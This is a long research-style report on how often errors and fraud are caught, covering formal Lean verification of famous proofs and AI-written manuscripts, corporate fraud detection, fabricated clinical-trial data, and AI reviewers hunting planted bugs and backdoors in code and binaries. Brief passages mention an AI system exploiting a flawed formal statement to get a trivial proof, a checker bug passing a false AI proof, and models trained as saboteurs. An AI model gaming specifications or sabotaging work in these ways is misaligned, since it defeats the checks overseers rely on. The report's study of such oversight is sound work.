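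In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a complete Lean version of the classification. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems found in the published articles were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but that 34 "noteworthy deviations" needed to be resolved. Quanta Magazine reports 96 errors in 47 papers, all minor and correctable. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of an error.

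The most substantial problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that its 1986 proof depends on an assertion that has counterexamples. One is the group PSL₂(49), according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu. It has 58,800 elements, while the largest group in the classification's list of exceptions has about 8 × 10⁵³. A fairly small counterexample to an assertion used in one of the best-known proofs in mathematics therefore went unreported for 40 years.

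Axiom repaired the proof with a new theorem, working with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the specialists writing the new version of the classification. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification both turned out to be true.

Ninety-six errors in 15,000 pages would be one every 156 pages, which seems low for such technical work. The real density may be higher. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents an initial plan that drew on 139 papers and books. If the 47 papers with errors were all among them, about a third of the sources had at least one error. The agents could also have bypassed some errors by proving a step differently, and nobody would have counted those. The referees' detection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody recorded how many errors the referees caught before publication.

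The check found many flawed arguments but no false main result. Mathematicians seem better at judging whether an important theorem is true than at verifying every step of its proof. They test a theorem against examples and other results and use it for years, so a false one has many chances to lead to a contradiction, while a faulty step in the proof of a true theorem may never lead to one.

Other formal checks fit this pattern:

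- In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof while helping to translate it for a computer. Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, passes on a report that he and his colleagues quickly fixed it.
- In 2026 Axiom's software found a gap in a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, hadn't noticed. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reports that when Kominers asked colleagues about it, they thought the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it.

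Kominers's colleagues filled in the gap from what they already believed, as expert readers normally do. This habit makes long proofs practical to read, but it also helps errors survive.

AI systems can look for errors in proofs without formalising them. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in a paper he had co-written in 2023, in a subtle calculation that he had doubted for some time. The results are encouraging, but we don't know how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

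### Proofs written by AI systems

New proofs by AI systems haven't had decades of use to expose a false result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presenting progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, such as a minus in place of a plus. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

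About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of those three did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code were withdrawn, which is less than 1%. Five weeks after the release, Xena still mentioned only those three. The model may make few serious mistakes, or few people may have read most of the manuscripts closely by then. The 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem also had no known counterexample for its first 40 years.

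The manuscripts also took little computing to produce compared with the work of checking them by hand. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each of the 400 manuscripts without code, checking them all would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Leike's conference papers, by contrast, take far longer to write than to review.

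Lean code can shift most of this work to a computer, but only for the statement that the code proves. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

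A later OpenAI release has a similar gap. In December 2026 the company published a Lean proof of a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space shaped like a four-dimensional sphere has the same fine structure as the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that infinitely many counterexamples exist. The Lean proof doesn't cover those claims, so readers still have to check them by hand.

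### What people still have to check

Once Lean has accepted a proof, people no longer have to search it for a broken step. They still have to check that the formal statement means what the author intended, which Lean can't do.

Xena gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean statement is about "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. This mistake does little damage, because nobody could get Lean to accept a proof of a false statement.

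A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician John Baez describes how Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, found a trivial proof of one of Paul Erdős's problems by exploiting an error in the formal statement. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Lean users examined code that supposedly solved a famous problem in mathematical physics. One of its theorems required only an object of a certain type and the statement "True", so an object with an empty list of physical fields satisfied it. Lean also rejected parts of the code.

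The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, the Xena blog counts about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions out of 43.1 million lines in total, so a person would have to check only about one line in 7,700. Even so, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups.

According to Xena, the best evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom proved the theorem with them. A random mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong, and then no proof would exist. This check works well against honest errors, but less well if someone chooses a wrong definition because it makes the theorem easier to prove.

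Checking a formalised statement can require little training. Taylor, a mathematician with limited programming experience, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to confidently check that AI systems had formalised his papers correctly. He already knew exactly what each theorem should mean, but someone checking a stranger's work would have to understand the mathematics first.

Quanta Magazine reports that a Meta paper from May 2026 claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks but was riddled with errors. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but worry that doing it as fast as possible, as some have urged, could do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could affect every later theorem that uses it.

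Readers also have to run the code themselves or trust someone who has. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at the company's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Finally, the checker itself can have a bug. AInauten's *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet* mentions a demonstration in which a bug in the verification method let a false AI-generated proof pass. One defence is to run important proofs through a second checker written by different people, since the two programs are unlikely to share a bug.

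## How often do auditors and data checks catch deliberate fraud?

People who commit fraud have a strong reason to hide it well, unlike the people in most of the evidence so far. An employee who steals or a doctor who invents patients for a medical trial could lose a career if caught, whereas mathematicians gain little from a false step in a proof and most would rather know about it. But nobody planted these frauds as a test, so nobody knows how many there were, and researchers have had to estimate detection rates indirectly.

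### How frauds at work come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects details of cases its members have handled. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median loss was $104,000, and a fifth of cases cost $1 million or more.

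The fraudsters tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of the cases. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%. They created false electronic files in 28% and altered existing ones in 28%. An auditor who checks a company's records may therefore be reading documents that the fraudster produced to mislead auditors.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audits, done by the organisation's own staff, found 15%, and routine reviews by managers found 13%. External audits, done by an independent accounting firm, found 2%, while 4% were discovered by accident.

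These are shares of the frauds that came to light, so the 2% doesn't mean that external auditors miss 98% of the frauds they could find. External auditors mainly check whether a company's accounts are broadly right, and a theft of $104,000 may be too small to matter at a large company. Some of the victims may not have had an external audit at all. An auditor who comes once a year also can't discover a fraud that the fraudster's colleague has already reported. Audits may also deter some people from committing fraud, which would leave fewer frauds for auditors to find.

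Even so, tips exposed far more frauds than any other method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips alone exposed about 24% of the frauds, well above the share that internal audits caught. Customers supplied 21% of the tips and vendors 11%.

People close to a fraud often know things the records don't show. A false invoice may satisfy an auditor, but a warehouse worker knows the goods never arrived. In the bathroom example, an apprentice who watched the builder leave out the waterproof layer knows it is missing without using a moisture meter.

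*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found a similar pattern in all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators, rather than on the obvious candidates: investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Gaining a better reputation seemed a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases.

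Organisations can make tips easier to give by setting up a formal way to report fraud, such as a hotline. In ACFE's data, frauds lasted a median of 11 months and cost a median of $100,000 in organisations that had one, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in those that didn't. Organisations with a hotline probably have other good controls too, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

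The fraudster's rank made a larger difference. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. Senior people control more of the records, and their subordinates may be afraid to report them. Many whistleblowers who don't use a formal channel go to their direct supervisor, which does little good if the supervisor is committing the fraud.

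ACFE's data can't show how often tips are wrong, because the report includes only confirmed frauds. If an organisation receives ten malicious or mistaken accusations for each true one, finding fraud through tips is much harder than the 43% figure implies. The report's finding that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign has the same limitation. The signs that ACFE links to the largest losses include refusing to take vacations and being unusually close to a vendor or customer. Many honest people also do these things, and without knowing how many, a manager can't tell how strongly either sign points to fraud.

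### Estimating the frauds nobody caught

ACFE's report includes only frauds that somebody caught, so it has the same problem as the town's list of 40 missing waterproof layers. Including the uncaught frauds could even change the ranking of detection methods. If there are frauds that colleagues can't see and only a thorough audit would reveal, they are missing from the data wherever nobody did one.

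ACFE acknowledges that its 2,402 cases, which add up to $3.4 billion, do not include all fraud. It also asked examiners to estimate the total, and they put it at 5% of an organisation's revenue, or more than $5.5 trillion a year worldwide. That estimate is an informed guess that nobody can check.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. About a fifth of large public companies had Andersen as their auditor that year, and they all had to find a new one. The new auditors had strong reason to examine these companies closely. Journalists, investors and short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls, were also searching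 Andersen's former clients for another scandal like Enron's.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. The former clients could not have foreseen losing Andersen as their auditor, so they had no chance to change their behaviour in advance. The comparison included only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

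Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Let *p* be the share of companies committing fraud, and *d* the share of frauds that people normally catch. The share of ordinary companies caught committing fraud is then *p* × *d*. Researchers can observe this product but neither of its parts.
2. Assume that Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to have committed fraud before the collapse. If the extra scrutiny caught a share *a* of their frauds, the share of them caught is *p* × *a*.
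3. Dividing the first product by the second cancels the unknown *p* and leaves *d*/*a*.
4. Assume that the extra scrutiny caught everything, so that *a* = 1. The ratio is then *d*, the normal detection rate.

For example, if 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of former Andersen clients were caught, the normal detection rate would be a third. If some frauds went undetected despite the extra scrutiny, *a* is less than 1 and the normal rate is lower, so Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound.

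The estimated detection rate varied across four measures of misconduct. It was 29% for frauds that auditors had exposed, 34% for companies that had to correct their accounts for something worse than a clerical error, 47% for frauds alleged in shareholder lawsuits, and 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. The best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

On that estimate, people normally catch about one corporate fraud in three. Dyck and colleagues combined this rate with the number of companies caught in an average year and concluded that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud, which mostly means misleading investors.

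The result depends heavily on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies. If they had committed one and a half times as much fraud, the same figures would imply that people normally catch half of all frauds rather than a third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in the three years before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Some of those comparisons count only frauds that people caught, so they would miss a difference if Andersen had overlooked more fraud than other auditors. Others use warning signs in published accounts, and these are stronger evidence for the assumption because they don't depend on anyone being caught.

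They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, and found that the difference between the groups had disappeared. This suggests that Andersen's clients were not permanently more dishonest. It also counts against the idea that the extra scrutiny merely exposed frauds a little earlier, because there should then have been fewer frauds left to find at former Andersen clients.

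False alarms are harder to rule out. Most of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether anyone had intended to deceive, and Dyck and colleagues call the frauds alleged. A company may also have to correct its accounts because of an honest error. After Enron, a nervous new auditor might have insisted on correcting a doubtful figure that another auditor would have accepted. If some of the extra findings were false alarms, people normally catch more than a third of real frauds, and the estimate isn't an upper bound.

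The estimate also depends on which measures are used. The best estimate, 33%, combines the two measures that auditors were most likely to have caught after the collapse, which also have the lowest detection rates. Combining all four gives 38%. The number of cases is also small, with only 21 frauds exposed by auditors. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the detection rate at one quarter and the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

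These objections make "a third" a rough figure, but the basic observation is hard to explain away. In the University of Toronto article *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck says that companies that came under special scrutiny had three times as much detected fraud. Many frauds evidently went undetected until people had a strong reason to look.

This estimate counts frauds exposed by anyone, including employees and journalists, so the detection rate for auditors alone must be lower. If people catch a third of frauds, and internal audits account for 15% of those caught, then internal audits catch about 5% of all frauds. This figure is only illustrative, because it combines data on large American companies with data on organisations of all sizes worldwide.

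### False data in medical trials

Medical researchers who invent data are less likely to be reported by a whistleblower if they work alone, and journals rarely audit them. For a long time the main check was peer review, and the reviewers usually didn't have the patients' records.

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a way to check trials using only the summary figures in the published paper. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups will differ a little in traits such as age and weight, and statisticians know roughly how much difference to expect. Groups that are too alike or too different suggest that something went wrong. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, Carlisle reported in 2012 that one researcher's trials were highly unlikely to have come from proper random assignment, and an investigation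 led to the retraction of 172 papers.

The researcher was Yoshitaka Fujii, and three other scientists had used statistical evidence to question his data 12 years earlier. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019) recounts that a reviewer thought the three were on a "crusade" against Fujii, and that no investigation followed.

Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 published trials. Akst reports in *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* that around 80 of them, or 1.6%, raised concern. Carlisle said some of the problems could be simple mistakes.

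He then assessed 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with anonymous details of each patient, so he could check more than the summaries (Lowe 2023, *Too Many Bad Clinical Trials*).

Carlisle judged that 73 of the 526 trials (14%) contained false data and that 43 (8%) were so flawed that nobody could trust them, according to *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*. He called the latter "zombie" trials. Among those with patient records, the shares were 44% and 26%, as *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for the rest:

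| | With patient records (153 trials) | Without patient records (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Contained false data | about 67 (44%) | about 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" trials | about 40 (26%) | about 3 (1%) |

The same expert identified false data more than 20 times as often with the records as without them. The 2% rate without records is close to the 1.6% from Carlisle's earlier search of published trials, which also relied on summaries.

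The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Carlisle didn't choose at random which records to request. At first he asked for them when a manuscript looked suspicious, and those trials were more likely to contain false data. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) helps show how much this matters by analysing some of the same trials again. It examined 209 trials submitted between March 2019 and March 2020. By then the journal was routinely requesting records for all trials from the countries that submitted the most, and for any trial it had provisionally accepted.

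Of these 209 trials, 138 came with patient records. Investigators found problems serious enough to justify retraction in 35 trials, all of them among the 138. If such problems were equally common in the other 71, investigators missed about 18 trials that had them. Carlisle's early habit of requesting records from trials he found suspicious can't explain much of the difference in detection, since most of his 153 sets of records came from this later period. But trials from the chosen countries may have contained more false data than others, which would exaggerate the benefit of having the records.

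Bramley and colleagues also provide evidence that doesn't depend on which trials came with records. In 14 of the 35 worst trials, the only faults anyone found were in the patient data, such as repeated patients or impossible values, so a referee who had only the manuscript could not have seen them.

Other features of the trials didn't reliably identify the bad ones either. Each of the 35 worst trials took place at a single hospital or other centre, and they tended to have fewer authors, but the same was true of many sound trials. Researchers had registered 94% of the 35 in advance, compared with 93% of the others. Bramley and colleagues also scored the suspect trials with a standard tool for judging whether a trial's design and reporting could bias its result. Someone who invents data can also describe an excellent trial, and the tool rated 34% of the 35 worst trials as high risk, compared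 with 44% of 27 trials with less serious problems.

None of this yields a true detection rate or false alarm rate, because nobody knows which trials were really fraudulent. Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that the classifications were subjective. The TRACT article calls the trials in Carlisle's 26% "entirely fabricated", which goes further than the evidence, since incompetence can also put a trial beyond rescue. As *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* points out, data checks can reveal impossible or improbable numbers, but only an investigation can determine whether the cause was fraud or honest error.

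Asking for a trial's records is usually enough to obtain them. For nine months from June 2023, the journal emailed researchers to request the patient data from trials it had sent for peer review. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that they supplied the data for 59 of 68 trials (87%), although most manuscripts had said nothing about sharing data. Researchers from six trials then told the journal that they had found errors in their own manuscripts. One group withdrew its paper without sending anything, which may or may not have indicated guilt.

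The journal got these results by asking for the data, before anyone had analysed it. Bramley suggests that authors check their work when they expect someone else to check it. A dishonest author who expects the request can also prepare for it, so Carlisle's first look at records that authors hadn't expected to share may have found unusually many problems.

Authors have less reason to cooperate after publication. People who use published trials often have to work without the records, and some rely on checklists of warning signs instead. One group applied such a checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews and concluded that 95 (25%) should be excluded. Excluding them made an important difference to the conclusions of six reviews, or to the implications of those conclusions. Such changes matter to patients, but a trial that fails a checklist isn't necessarily false.

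### Can statistics tell invented data from real data?

Most of the statistical checks became known through famous cases in which they seemed to work, and those cases are little help in estimating how often the checks fail. Hartgerink and colleagues asked researchers to make up data, then compared it with real data to measure how often the checks catch fabrication and how often they raise false alarms.

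Hartgerink and colleagues began with an estimate that 2% of scholars admit to having fabricated or falsified results at least once. Only around a dozen cases become public each year among the several hundred thousand researchers in the United States and the Netherlands, so they suggested a detection rate below 1%. But this compares misconduct over a whole career with cases made public in a single year. If there are 300,000 researchers, 2% is 6,000 people, and a dozen cases a year for 30 years would be 360, or 6% of them. That is still very low, and the true rate could be lower, since some fabricators probably don't admit it in surveys.

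For the first experiment, 39 psychology researchers each invented summary results for four studies of the anchoring effect, in which an irrelevant number influences people's estimates. They knew the experimenters would use statistics to try to catch them. Nearly all received a $30 gift card, and the three whose data were hardest to detect won another $50. The real data came from 36 laboratories that had run the same four studies as part of a large public project.

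The checks flagged a set of results if it would be very unlikely to arise by chance in honest research. This is how some of them did:

| Check | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Real sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether "no difference" results were too neat, comparing men and women | 12 (31%) | 6 (17%) |
| Whether the spread of the numbers was too uniform, treating all the studies as alike | 39 (100%) | 36 (100%) |
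| The same, allowing for differences between the studies | 9 (23%) | 0 (0%) |
| The combination of checks planned in advance | 19 (49%) | 16 (44%) |
| The combination that flagged the most fabricated sets | 25 (64%) | 15 (42%) |

The best single check caught fewer than a quarter of the fabricated sets, though it raised no false alarms. The combinations of checks caught more but wrongly flagged over 40% of the honest laboratories, and the planned combination was barely better than choosing at random.

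The second and third checks in the table differ only in whether they assume that the numbers in all four studies vary by the same amount. The amounts naturally differ, because the studies measured very different things, such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in a day. Assuming they were equal led the check to flag everybody, or nobody when the spread was measured another way. Hartgerink and colleagues noticed the problem only after seeing the results, so the corrected check still needs a test on new data.

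A simpler check used the size of the main effect. Given one fabricated and one real result, it ranked the fabricated one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with up to 83% for the corrected check on spread. Both checks are therefore informative, but an editor has to decide about one paper at a time, usually without a matching real one for comparison.

In the second experiment, 28 researchers invented raw data, with figures for each participant, for a classic test of reaction times. Hartgerink and colleagues compared these with 21 real datasets. Three kinds of check now performed "fairly well to excellent", while a fourth, which looked for unusual patterns in the digits, did no better than chance. The two experiments used different tasks and different fabricators, so they don't prove that the checks worked better because they had raw data. But the result fits what happened at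 *Anaesthesia*. Someone who invents a full set of records has to get many more details right than someone who invents a few averages.

The fabricators were competing for a small prize and weren't risking their careers. A real fraudster might be more careful, or might be less careful because nobody had announced a test. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) describes the research on these tools as largely inconsistent.

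Hartgerink and colleagues argue against using the checks to screen large numbers of papers automatically. A rough calculation supports them. Even if the best check from the first experiment had a false alarm rate of 2%, it would raise no false alarms in a sample of 36 honest laboratories about half the time. Suppose a journal used that check to screen 1,000 papers, of which 20 contained fabricated data. It would catch about five of the 20 and wrongly flag about 20 honest papers, so four out of five flags would be false. The check could do some good if editors responded to each flag by asking for the raw data, but accusing the researchers of fraud would mostly harm honest people.

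## How well do AI reviewers find errors that were planted for them?

When errors are planted for an AI reviewer, we can measure what share it finds, which we can't do for auditors because nobody knows how many frauds they miss. Researchers have planted errors in code, exam solutions, compiled programs and lists of correct answers, as well as in the research papers described earlier. Anthropic has also trained models to act as saboteurs. Few of those hiding the errors tried as hard as a real adversary would, so the results mainly show how well AI reviewers do against moderate opposition.

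### OpenAI's code critics

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They wanted it to help the people whose ratings OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT.

Researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Not all the contractors followed this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

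Contractors also reviewed the altered code without AI help. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and they could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

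McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard. The researchers were sure that better human reviewers existed, but these contractors were typical of the people rating ChatGPT's answers.

The models' lead over people was smaller on errors that nobody had planted. For a set of bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. These bugs were less serious than the planted ones and easier for people to spot, partly because the set included only bugs that a person had already caught.

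The models also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching bugs and inventing them by generating 28 versions of each critique and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. CriticGPT's detection rate therefore depends on how many false alarms its users will accept.

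Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms, though they did not catch them all. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that the people rating answers sometimes made mistakes after seeing an invented problem.

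CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second contractor marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Still, CriticGPT found serious problems that the first contractor had missed.

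An early AI critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct solution and a faulty one without running either. McAleese and colleagues had run ChatGPT many times on each problem to collect the solutions, but the critic had only one attempt at each. They suspected that this imbalance explained the failure. If so, the result doesn't show how well a critic does when it has as much computing as the model that wrote the solutions.

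*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI later put into daily use. The researchers chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many. The reviewer caught more bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run the code. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

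Trębacz and colleagues also found that the reviewer could recover a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing that went into writing the code. This is some of the most direct evidence that finding errors can take less computing than producing the work. But an earlier AI reviewer had found these bugs, so the test left out bugs that such reviewers tend to miss.

### Saying that a solution is wrong and naming the error

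A reviewer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. To test for this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) pairs long solutions with experts' notes on their errors. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar.

Only some of the errors were planted. GPT-4 drafted false solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions, and specialists rewrote most of them to make the errors subtler, aiming to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. The medical errors were GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions. Two clinicians assessed each answer, typically spending 29 minutes on it. In law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts checked every sentence of 452 AI-written arguments, and the tests used only the sentences they agreed on.

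On the science questions, OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions but also 45% of the sound ones. The specialists had marked the error in each flawed solution, and o3-mini identified it in only 62% of them. A model can reach the right verdict by solving the problem and comparing answers, without finding the faulty step. GPT-4o's verdicts scored about as well as o3-mini's on a combined measure, but it identified only 41% of the errors.

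The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between rejecting a solution and naming its error. The model had to identify the first error in each science solution, and people can reasonably disagree about where a misleading argument first goes wrong. Even a model that saw the correct solution next to the flawed one agreed with the specialists only 74% of the time. The AI model that decided whether two descriptions matched may also have made mistakes.

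McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge only whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics, which had to name the error, still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model for specific faults can evidently turn up errors that it misses when it gives only a verdict.

Recchia and colleagues also compared the models with human experts in several fields. The best model in each column is either o3-mini or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

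| Field | Correct verdicts, best model | Correct verdicts, experts | Errors named, best model | Errors named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 84% | 58% | 66% | 34% |
| Law | 89% | 90% | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 91% | 91% | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 84% | 92% | 72% | 87% |
| Programming | 97% | 98% | not measured | not measured |

By early 2025, the best models matched or beat experts in every subject except Lojban, which probably few people write about online. The medical comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the two clinicians who assessed each answer agreed only 52% of the time on these questions. Most of the clinicians also worked in Britain while the exam was American, so some of the clinicians' "errors" may reflect different medical practice. The surgery and Lojban experts checked only 20 arguments each, far fewer than the models did.

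People and models both struggled to find flaws in reasoning that led to the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues gave them arguments about whether a program worked. The best model and a human programmer each identified the flaw about 60% of the time when the argument's conclusion was wrong, but only 24% and 26% of the time, respectively, when it was right. Some of the flaws in the arguments with correct conclusions may be debatable, because in most of these cases only one of the two programmers who originally checked the argument saw anything wrong with it. Faulty steps in proofs of true theorems seem to go unnoticed for a similar reason.

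### Backdoors in compiled programs

Software usually runs as compiled machine code, which lacks most of the names and structure that make source code readable. A reviewer with only the compiled program has a much harder job than one with the source code.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested AI agents with a benchmark called BinaryAudit. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, such as web servers, and gave the agents the compiled versions and standard tools for analysing machine code. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, where.

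When Grabowski and colleagues launched the benchmark in February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro found 44%. The researchers hadn't tried to make the backdoors especially sophisticated and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily, but they reported no test of human reviewers. In a few tasks, the models only had to identify which of three programs contained backdoors, not locate them. These tasks were no easier, though the researchers had expected them to be.

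On clean programs, the models reported a problem 28% of the time. Grabowski and colleagues wanted a rate below 0.001% for practical use, because nearly all software is safe.

In late November 2026, the top score on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* was still 49%, now shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking doesn't include the newest models, so the unchanged score doesn't mean progress has stopped.

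OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its standard reasoning setting and 46% at a much higher one. It raised no false alarms at the higher setting, so a reviewer can sometimes catch more flaws without flagging more sound programs. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, far too few to show that a false alarm rate is below 0.001%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 17% of the clean programs. If one program in 1,000 contained a backdoor and the model performed as it did in this test, only about one in 350 of its reports would be right.

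### Missing items are harder to notice than wrong ones

In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the seven errors that every AI system missed were all omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a simpler setting. They took answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question, and either added a wrong answer or removed a right one. The AI models reviewing the keys caught added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones.

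Chen and colleagues also measured the false alarm rate, which is how often the models reported errors in unaltered keys. In one test, the key listed words that fit a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The detection rate for wrongly added words was 30 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate. For omitted words the difference was only 9 points, which could have been chance.

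In another test, the keys were lists of synonyms. For wrong additions, the detection rate was again higher than the false alarm rate, this time by 20 points. For omissions, it was 27 points lower than the false alarm rate, so a complaint that a synonym was missing was no sign that the researchers had removed one. Some of these "false alarms" may have been correct, though, because the researchers' reference dictionary leaves out some real synonyms.

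To notice an omission, a reviewer has to think of the missing answer, and the models were much worse at thinking of answers than at checking them. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a list of numbers and a rule such as "is even" or "is prime". The model judged every number correctly when asked about each one separately, but scored 0.79 out of 1 when it had to write out all the numbers that fitted the rule.

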